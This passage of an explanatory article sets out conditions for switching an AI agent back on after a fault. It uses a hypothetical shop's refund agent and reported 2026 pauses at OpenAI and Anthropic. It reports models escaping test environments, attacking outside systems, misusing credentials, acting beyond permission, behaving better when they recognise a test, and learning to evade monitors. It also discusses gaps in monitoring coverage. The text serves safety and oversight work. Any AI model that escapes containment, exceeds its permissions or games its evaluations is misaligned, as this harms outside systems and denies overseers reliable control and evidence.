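The shop's 200-dollar limit works like the approved budget in the third row. But the scheme treats any content deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible, so under its suggested rules the agent could not answer a customer on its own. Waghmare and Sufi say the classes don't measure severity, so the shop has to judge that separately. People can also disagree about which class a tool belongs in. When Sufi rated 148 tools with AI assistance, only about half the ratings matched the draft list, and most of the others were stricter.

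Their recovery tests are more useful. In one, an agent edited a file, another writer changed it afterwards, and the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This removed the agent's mistake but erased the other writer's work in all eight cases. A program that merged the versions kept the later work if it was in a different paragraph, and left the conflict to a person if both had changed the same line. Replit's rollback has the same trade-off, since its guide warns that rolling back discards all changes made after the checkpoint.

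Some things can't be taken back. The shop can delete a chat message, but the customer may have a screenshot. If a key has leaked, restoring the old configuration restores the same key, which the thief can still use. The shop has to cancel the key, issue a new one, and search the payment service's log for anything the thief did before the cancellation.

Delaying such actions is often easier than repairing their effects. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) proposes an outbox that holds an agent's outward-facing actions until software has validated them. During that hold of an hour or a day, an irreversible action can still be cancelled, much like a deletion during Railway's 48 hours. Customers waiting for refunds would probably accept an hour's delay, but someone waiting for an answer in a chat would not.

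The shop should also rehearse its recovery, because a documented undo can fail in unexpected circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi tested the standard way to undo a saved change in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. It worked in ordinary cases, but both times a merge was unfinished, it lost the record of that merge. In a rehearsal, staff would delete a copy of the order database, restore it from the backups, and record how long the restore took and which orders were missing. They would also withdraw a test payment key and time how long refunds kept going through. PocketOS could have learned from a rehearsal that its backups were in the same volume as its data.

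## What must be shown before an agent is switched on again?

The shop loses money every day its agent stays off, so somebody will soon propose switching it on again. The developers will probably have a repair by then, but they will still need evidence that it fixed the fault. Six conditions for switching the agent back on seem reasonable. No standard for agents requires all six, but each prevents a particular kind of failed restart.

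| Condition | What can go wrong without it | Evidence for the coffee grinder fault |
|---|---|---|
| The shop knows the cause | The repair removes a symptom, and the fault comes back in another form | The refund tool counted an empty amount as zero |
| Testers have reproduced the failure, and it no longer occurs | A clean result may be luck | The old tool pays a 350-dollar test order when the amount is empty, and the repaired tool refuses |
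| The look-back review is finished | Earlier damage goes unrepaired, and a second fault stays hidden | Both searches of past refunds return the same five cases |
| A monitor now exists that would have caught the fault | The next case goes unnoticed for as long as the first did | A daily check adds up the payment service's refunds by order and flags totals above 200 dollars without an approval |
| The changed configuration has passed a new pre-launch review on fresh cases | The repair breaks something else, or works only on cases the developers already knew | The old probes again, and refund requests that the developers have never seen |
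| Someone who did not make the repair has approved the restart | The people who missed the fault decide whether it is gone | The accountable person signs, after a reviewer outside the development team has run the probes |

The shop could meet all six for the grinder within days because the fault was in ordinary code. They are much harder to meet when the fault is in how a model behaves.

### Testing an explanation of the fault

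OpenAI's agents had turned a shared software repository into a message board, and in early July 2026 OpenAI restarted some tests before it understood what had gone wrong. OpenAI says it resumed cybersecurity evaluations once its security team had closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the repository. These steps were sensible, but they dealt with the repository without establishing why the agents were misusing it. The intrusion at Hugging Face came about a week later.

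Training partly explained the behaviour, and no repair to a repository could have changed that training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that it may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their intended tools didn't work, and some were rewarded for it.

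A plausible explanation still needs a test, and the most direct one is to put the suspected cause back and see whether the failure returns. The shop can do this in minutes by running the old refund tool on a copy of its systems, but doing it for a model's behaviour takes a training run.

Anthropic ran such a test in August. It suspected that training tasks which reward cheating had contributed to its own incidents, so it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that such training can cause this behaviour, but weaker evidence that it did so in the real incidents. Anthropic does not consider cheating in training the sole cause of those incidents.

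METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants companies to investigate serious incidents more broadly. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks an investigation should establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, and how training contributed. METR also asks whether the agent would have done something worse under other circumstances. This matters a lot for a restart, because a fix that addresses only the observed damage may leave the agent prone to cause more.

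### How many clean runs a repair needs

One call with an empty amount is enough to show whether the repaired refund tool rejects such calls, but ruling out a fault in the model's behaviour takes many runs, because the agent may fail only occasionally.

Suppose the agent refunds the wrong order in 1 of 200 refund chats, and the developers rewrite its instructions to prevent this. By the formula for clean test runs, the shop needs enough of them that an agent with the old failure rate would pass at most one time in 20:

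0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 = 597.6

The shop therefore needs 598 clean runs to exclude the old rate at 95 percent confidence. An unrepaired agent would get through 100 runs without a failure 61 percent of the time, and through 400 runs 13 percent of the time. Even after 598 clean runs, the agent could still make almost 50 wrong refunds in 10,000 chats. To exclude a rate of 1 in 2,000, the shop would need 5,990 clean runs.

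Test runs are evidence of a repair only if they include the condition that triggered the fault. Suppose the agent picks the wrong order only when a customer mentions two orders in one chat. Customers do this in 1 of 20 refund chats, and the agent then picks the wrong order 1 time in 10, so the overall error rate is 1 in 200. A random sample of 598 refund chats contains about 30 with two orders, and only those 30 test the repair. If every test case mentioned a single order, the agent could complete 6,000 runs without an error and still have the fault.

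Knowing the trigger also cuts the number of test runs needed to roughly a twentieth. The testers can write chats that all mention two orders, and 29 clean runs then rule out the old failure rate of 1 in 10.

The old failure rate is often uncertain. If the shop saw one failure in 200 runs, the true rate could be as low as 1 in 3,900, at 95 percent confidence. At a true rate of 1 in 2,000, an unrepaired agent would pass the 598-run test 74 percent of the time. The testers can avoid this problem by running the old and new versions under the same conditions. Suppose the old version fails in 8 of 40 two-order chats and the new version fails in none of 40. If the repair had no effect, all eight failures would occur in the old version's chats in only about one of 380 such comparisons.

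Replaying the original failure once proves little. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes how a model built for long tasks was put back into use, cautions that replayed runs won't always lead to the same unwanted action, because the model's behaviour varies by chance and OpenAI could reconstruct the original environment only imperfectly.

An agent may also, by chance, have behaved better in the original run than it usually would, so that run alone can be misleading. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the model kept attacking in most reruns from points in the same transcript.

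The final test needs new cases as well as many runs, because passing tests built from known failures is weak evidence that the agent has no other faults. The shop should still turn each failure into a test, since OpenAI found that better results on tests built from its incidents correlated with safer behaviour in use.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic explains that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one, and expects that other gaps remain. A new review that reuses only the old audit and the added exercise will probably miss those gaps too.

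### Good results from a model that recognises the test

Newer models did much better when Anthropic re-tested the behaviour behind the incidents. In its September replication of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

By November the rates had fallen further. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. A model could solve most of them only by leaving the environment. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) gives results from Siren, an evaluation of routine tasks in weakened environments, which Anthropic published on 24 November.

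| Model | Scenarios with use of outside files or credentials, per Help Net Security | Scenarios with misuse in Siren, per Exame |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The table does not prove that the repair worked, because Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was in a test more often than earlier Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. In the September replication, too, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was a simulation.

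XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disagree about how much of newer models' better behavior is due to better training and how much to awareness of the test.

Clean runs are weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises the test in 80 percent of runs and always behaves well in those. Then only about 120 of 598 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.5 to 2.5 percent. The shop can reduce the problem by replaying real customer chats on a full copy of its systems, which looks more like ordinary work than invented cases do. It can't eliminate the problem, so it has good reason to keep watching the agent closely after the restart.

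### Searching the past and watching for the next case

OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have resumed some work while they were still searching their records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The review was apparently still under way in late October, three weeks after training had resumed. Anthropic had resumed external cybersecurity tests by 31 August and reported the results of its widest search on 9 September. In that search, a first scan of 481 million transcripts found 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed.

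A complete search could take months. A workable compromise is to restore each permission once the search related to it is finished. The shop could let the agent read orders while the search of refunds continues, as long as nothing suggests that reading orders caused the problem.

The operator can test whether a new monitor would have caught the fault by running the incident's stored records through it. When Anthropic did this, its new live monitors, which block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour. The automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A new set of monitors, built in response to the incidents to review transcripts afterwards, would have missed the most serious one because they relied on the model's mistaken account of its situation.

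A monitor also has to cover the activity in question. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* gives METR's estimate that only about 75 to 94 percent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The share of violations that a monitor catches is at most:

share caught = share of activity covered × detection rate

A monitor with a 95 percent detection rate catches 71 percent of violations if it covers 75 percent of activity, and 89 percent if it covers 94 percent. METR's estimate describes the system up to 21 July, which OpenAI was already expanding.

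If training lowers a model's reward whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour. Anthropic therefore modified the monitor it uses during training to avoid encouraging evasion. The shop doesn't train its model, but its developers could make a similar mistake by rewriting the prompt until the alerts stop.

### Who decides, and on whom the burden falls

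In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It had been producing tasks faster than it could check them, and had discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. The teams that owned the tasks tested and repaired them, and each repaired task had to pass a rebuilt review before it could return to training. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use.

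Separate reviewers were not enough, because some of them dismissed valid flags. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing flags. Someone approving a restart can make the same mistake, particularly if the developers are waiting and the agent looks fine.

It helps to decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the teams on call are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that one of the most urgent alerts is false. The shop should likewise leave the agent off until somebody has shown that it meets the conditions for a restart.

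OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A company under pressure to ship has an obvious reason to turn the monitor off to save money once the incident is no longer fresh, so the approval should state how long the monitor has to stay on.

### What can return when nobody knows the cause

Sometimes the first condition can't be met. In September, Anthropic searched its models and training data for the origin of the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident and found no definitive root cause. It found examples of the reasoning in training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on. More training on good behaviour reduced the problem, which may explain why newer models improved, but it doesn't explain where the problem came from.

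Anthropic knew that the models could reach real systems because the isolation was missing. It could repair the isolation and resume its tests without explaining the models' behaviour. This suggests that while the cause of the agent's behaviour is unknown, the shop should restore an action only if some control keeps the worst outcome acceptable whatever the cause turns out to be.

Suppose the agent has sent one customer another customer's address, and nobody can find out why.

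| Action | Restore it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Yes, with a key limited to the signed-in customer | The database refuses everyone else's records |
| Draft replies | Yes, if a person reads and sends each one | The agent can't send a leak by itself |
| Issue refunds | Yes, with approval for each | The approver sees the order and the amount before money moves |
| Send replies alone | No | Nobody can take back an address once a stranger has read it |

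Each of these permissions should expire after a fixed period, such as 30 days, unless the accountable person renews it. Otherwise the shop will gradually stop looking for the cause, because the agent will be useful enough even if nobody finds it.

A drawback of this rule is that it could keep an agent restricted forever, since a model's behaviour may have no single cause to find. If no cause is found, the shop can still use statistical evidence to justify relaxing the restrictions, but it will need far more of it. Without a known trigger, the testers can't concentrate on the risky cases and have to draw large random samples from real use.

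If a shop relies on containment without knowing why the agent misbehaved, it can't be sure that it has chosen the right controls. Two independent controls, such as a limited key and a person who reads the replies, give some protection against this.

### The restarts at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have described five pauses from 2026 in enough detail to compare. OpenAI disclosed the end of the latest pause in its 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

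| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Conditions for return | What stayed off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model (post of 20 July) | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | Internal access to the model | Tests built from the incidents, more training, a monitor for whole trajectories, replays | Anything beyond limited internal access |
| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face incident, and signs of dangerous cyber capability in Astra, then unreleased | Runs that could execute code or use internet tools; for two weeks, reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring, decided workload by workload | As of 18 August, many Astra workloads and the largest planned training run |
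| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Attack tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown | Internet access |
| Anthropic, April | Flawed training tasks, and accidental training on models' reasoning | Changes to training tasks | Repair and re-certification | Flagged tasks, until repaired |
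| Anthropic, summer | The incidents in its cybersecurity tests | Outside and, briefly, internal cybersecurity tests; higher-risk training tasks | Live blocking, stronger isolation, rules for outside partners | As of 31 August, some high-risk training tasks |

The long-running model had acted where it was not allowed to, through steps that each looked acceptable on their own. OpenAI's new monitor therefore checks the whole trajectory and can pause a session. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and trained this model to do better. OpenAI then replayed a small set of past failures. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be minor.

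This restart comes closest to meeting the six conditions, but it has gaps. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the weeks since access returned, but it doesn't give the number of sessions, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the rate. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether it was a false alarm, and a user who wants the work finished is hardly an independent approver.

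The August pause is harder to assess because it had two motives. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. OpenAI's safety framework had also committed it to pausing if a model reached the critical level for cybersecurity. According to Fortune, the pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety.

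The passage of two weeks doesn't by itself show that anything is ready. The workload-by-workload return is more convincing because each workload had to meet the new requirements before it resumed. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first. It also set stricter requirements for Astra than for other models, with monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only in training and tests.

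After the 11-day pause in September, OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it repaired.

The Tribune reports that OpenAI's testing found no way to get online that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from the monitors. There could still be a difficult route, or one that the monitors would notice, so the continued ban on internet access is probably more reassuring than the test result. Eleven days is also a short time for diagnosis, attack tests and repairs, though a large company can run many tests at once.

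Anthropic's summer restart depended on how risky each activity was. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* quotes the company as saying it paused to gain time for real-time monitoring and stronger test environments. Internal tests resumed once these were in place. Outside partners had to commit to the new isolation rules and to a live monitor that ends the exercise if the model leaves its permitted scope. Most training resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for a manual review and others for a better monitor. Holding back those tasks seems right, because a general improvement in monitoring doesn't show that a particular flawed task is safe.

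### What outside reviewers have checked

Companies have reasons to describe their own restarts favorably, so it matters who else has reviewed those restarts. METR took part in most of the outside reviews, but its access varied a lot.

In August, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. They concentrated on the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of their report. They did not study whether OpenAI was ready to resume.

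METR and Redwood also examined OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

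*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of Anthropic's August account of its risks. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

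METR was due to begin a deeper investigation of Anthropic's incidents in September, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. It doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November report on the pace of Anthropic's research is separate from this investigation.

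That November work gives a reason to be cautious about company accounts. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating. METR could compare the public report with a private version and internal data, which ordinary readers can't do, but Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish.

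None of these reviews approved a restart. To approve one, an outside reviewer would need to see the repaired system, run new tests on it, and have the right to publish a negative result.

### Returning in stages or all at once

For the coffee grinder fault, a full return is reasonable as soon as the six conditions are met, because the faulty code is gone, the probes cover the empty amount, and a slow return would mainly keep customers waiting. A staged return makes more sense for faults in the model's behaviour, where tests before the restart leave real uncertainty.

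The shop can restore the agent in stages, either by customer or by permission. If it restores the agent for only 5 percent of customers, it will see about four refund calls a day and need 160 days to collect 598. If it restores the agent for everyone but has a person approve each refund, it will collect them in eight days. At a dollar per check, this costs 598 dollars, and an attentive approver stops the wrong refunds before they are paid. About 30 of the chats will mention two orders, so the sample will also include the trigger.

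After that, the shop could let the agent refund up to 50 dollars alone, and later restore the full 200-dollar limit. Each step, including any small adjustment along the way, changes the control configuration and therefore needs a signature. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately conservative, then tuned them to interrupt users less. Such tuning may be justified, but a series of small relaxations can restore an agent's full permissions without anyone having approved that.

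Staging has drawbacks too. Approvers get tired, customers wait longer, and each intermediate configuration can have its own faults. The shop can limit these drawbacks by deciding in advance how long each stage will last and what result would end it early. A single refund to the wrong order during the eight days should send the agent back to the testers and reset the count of clean runs to zero.
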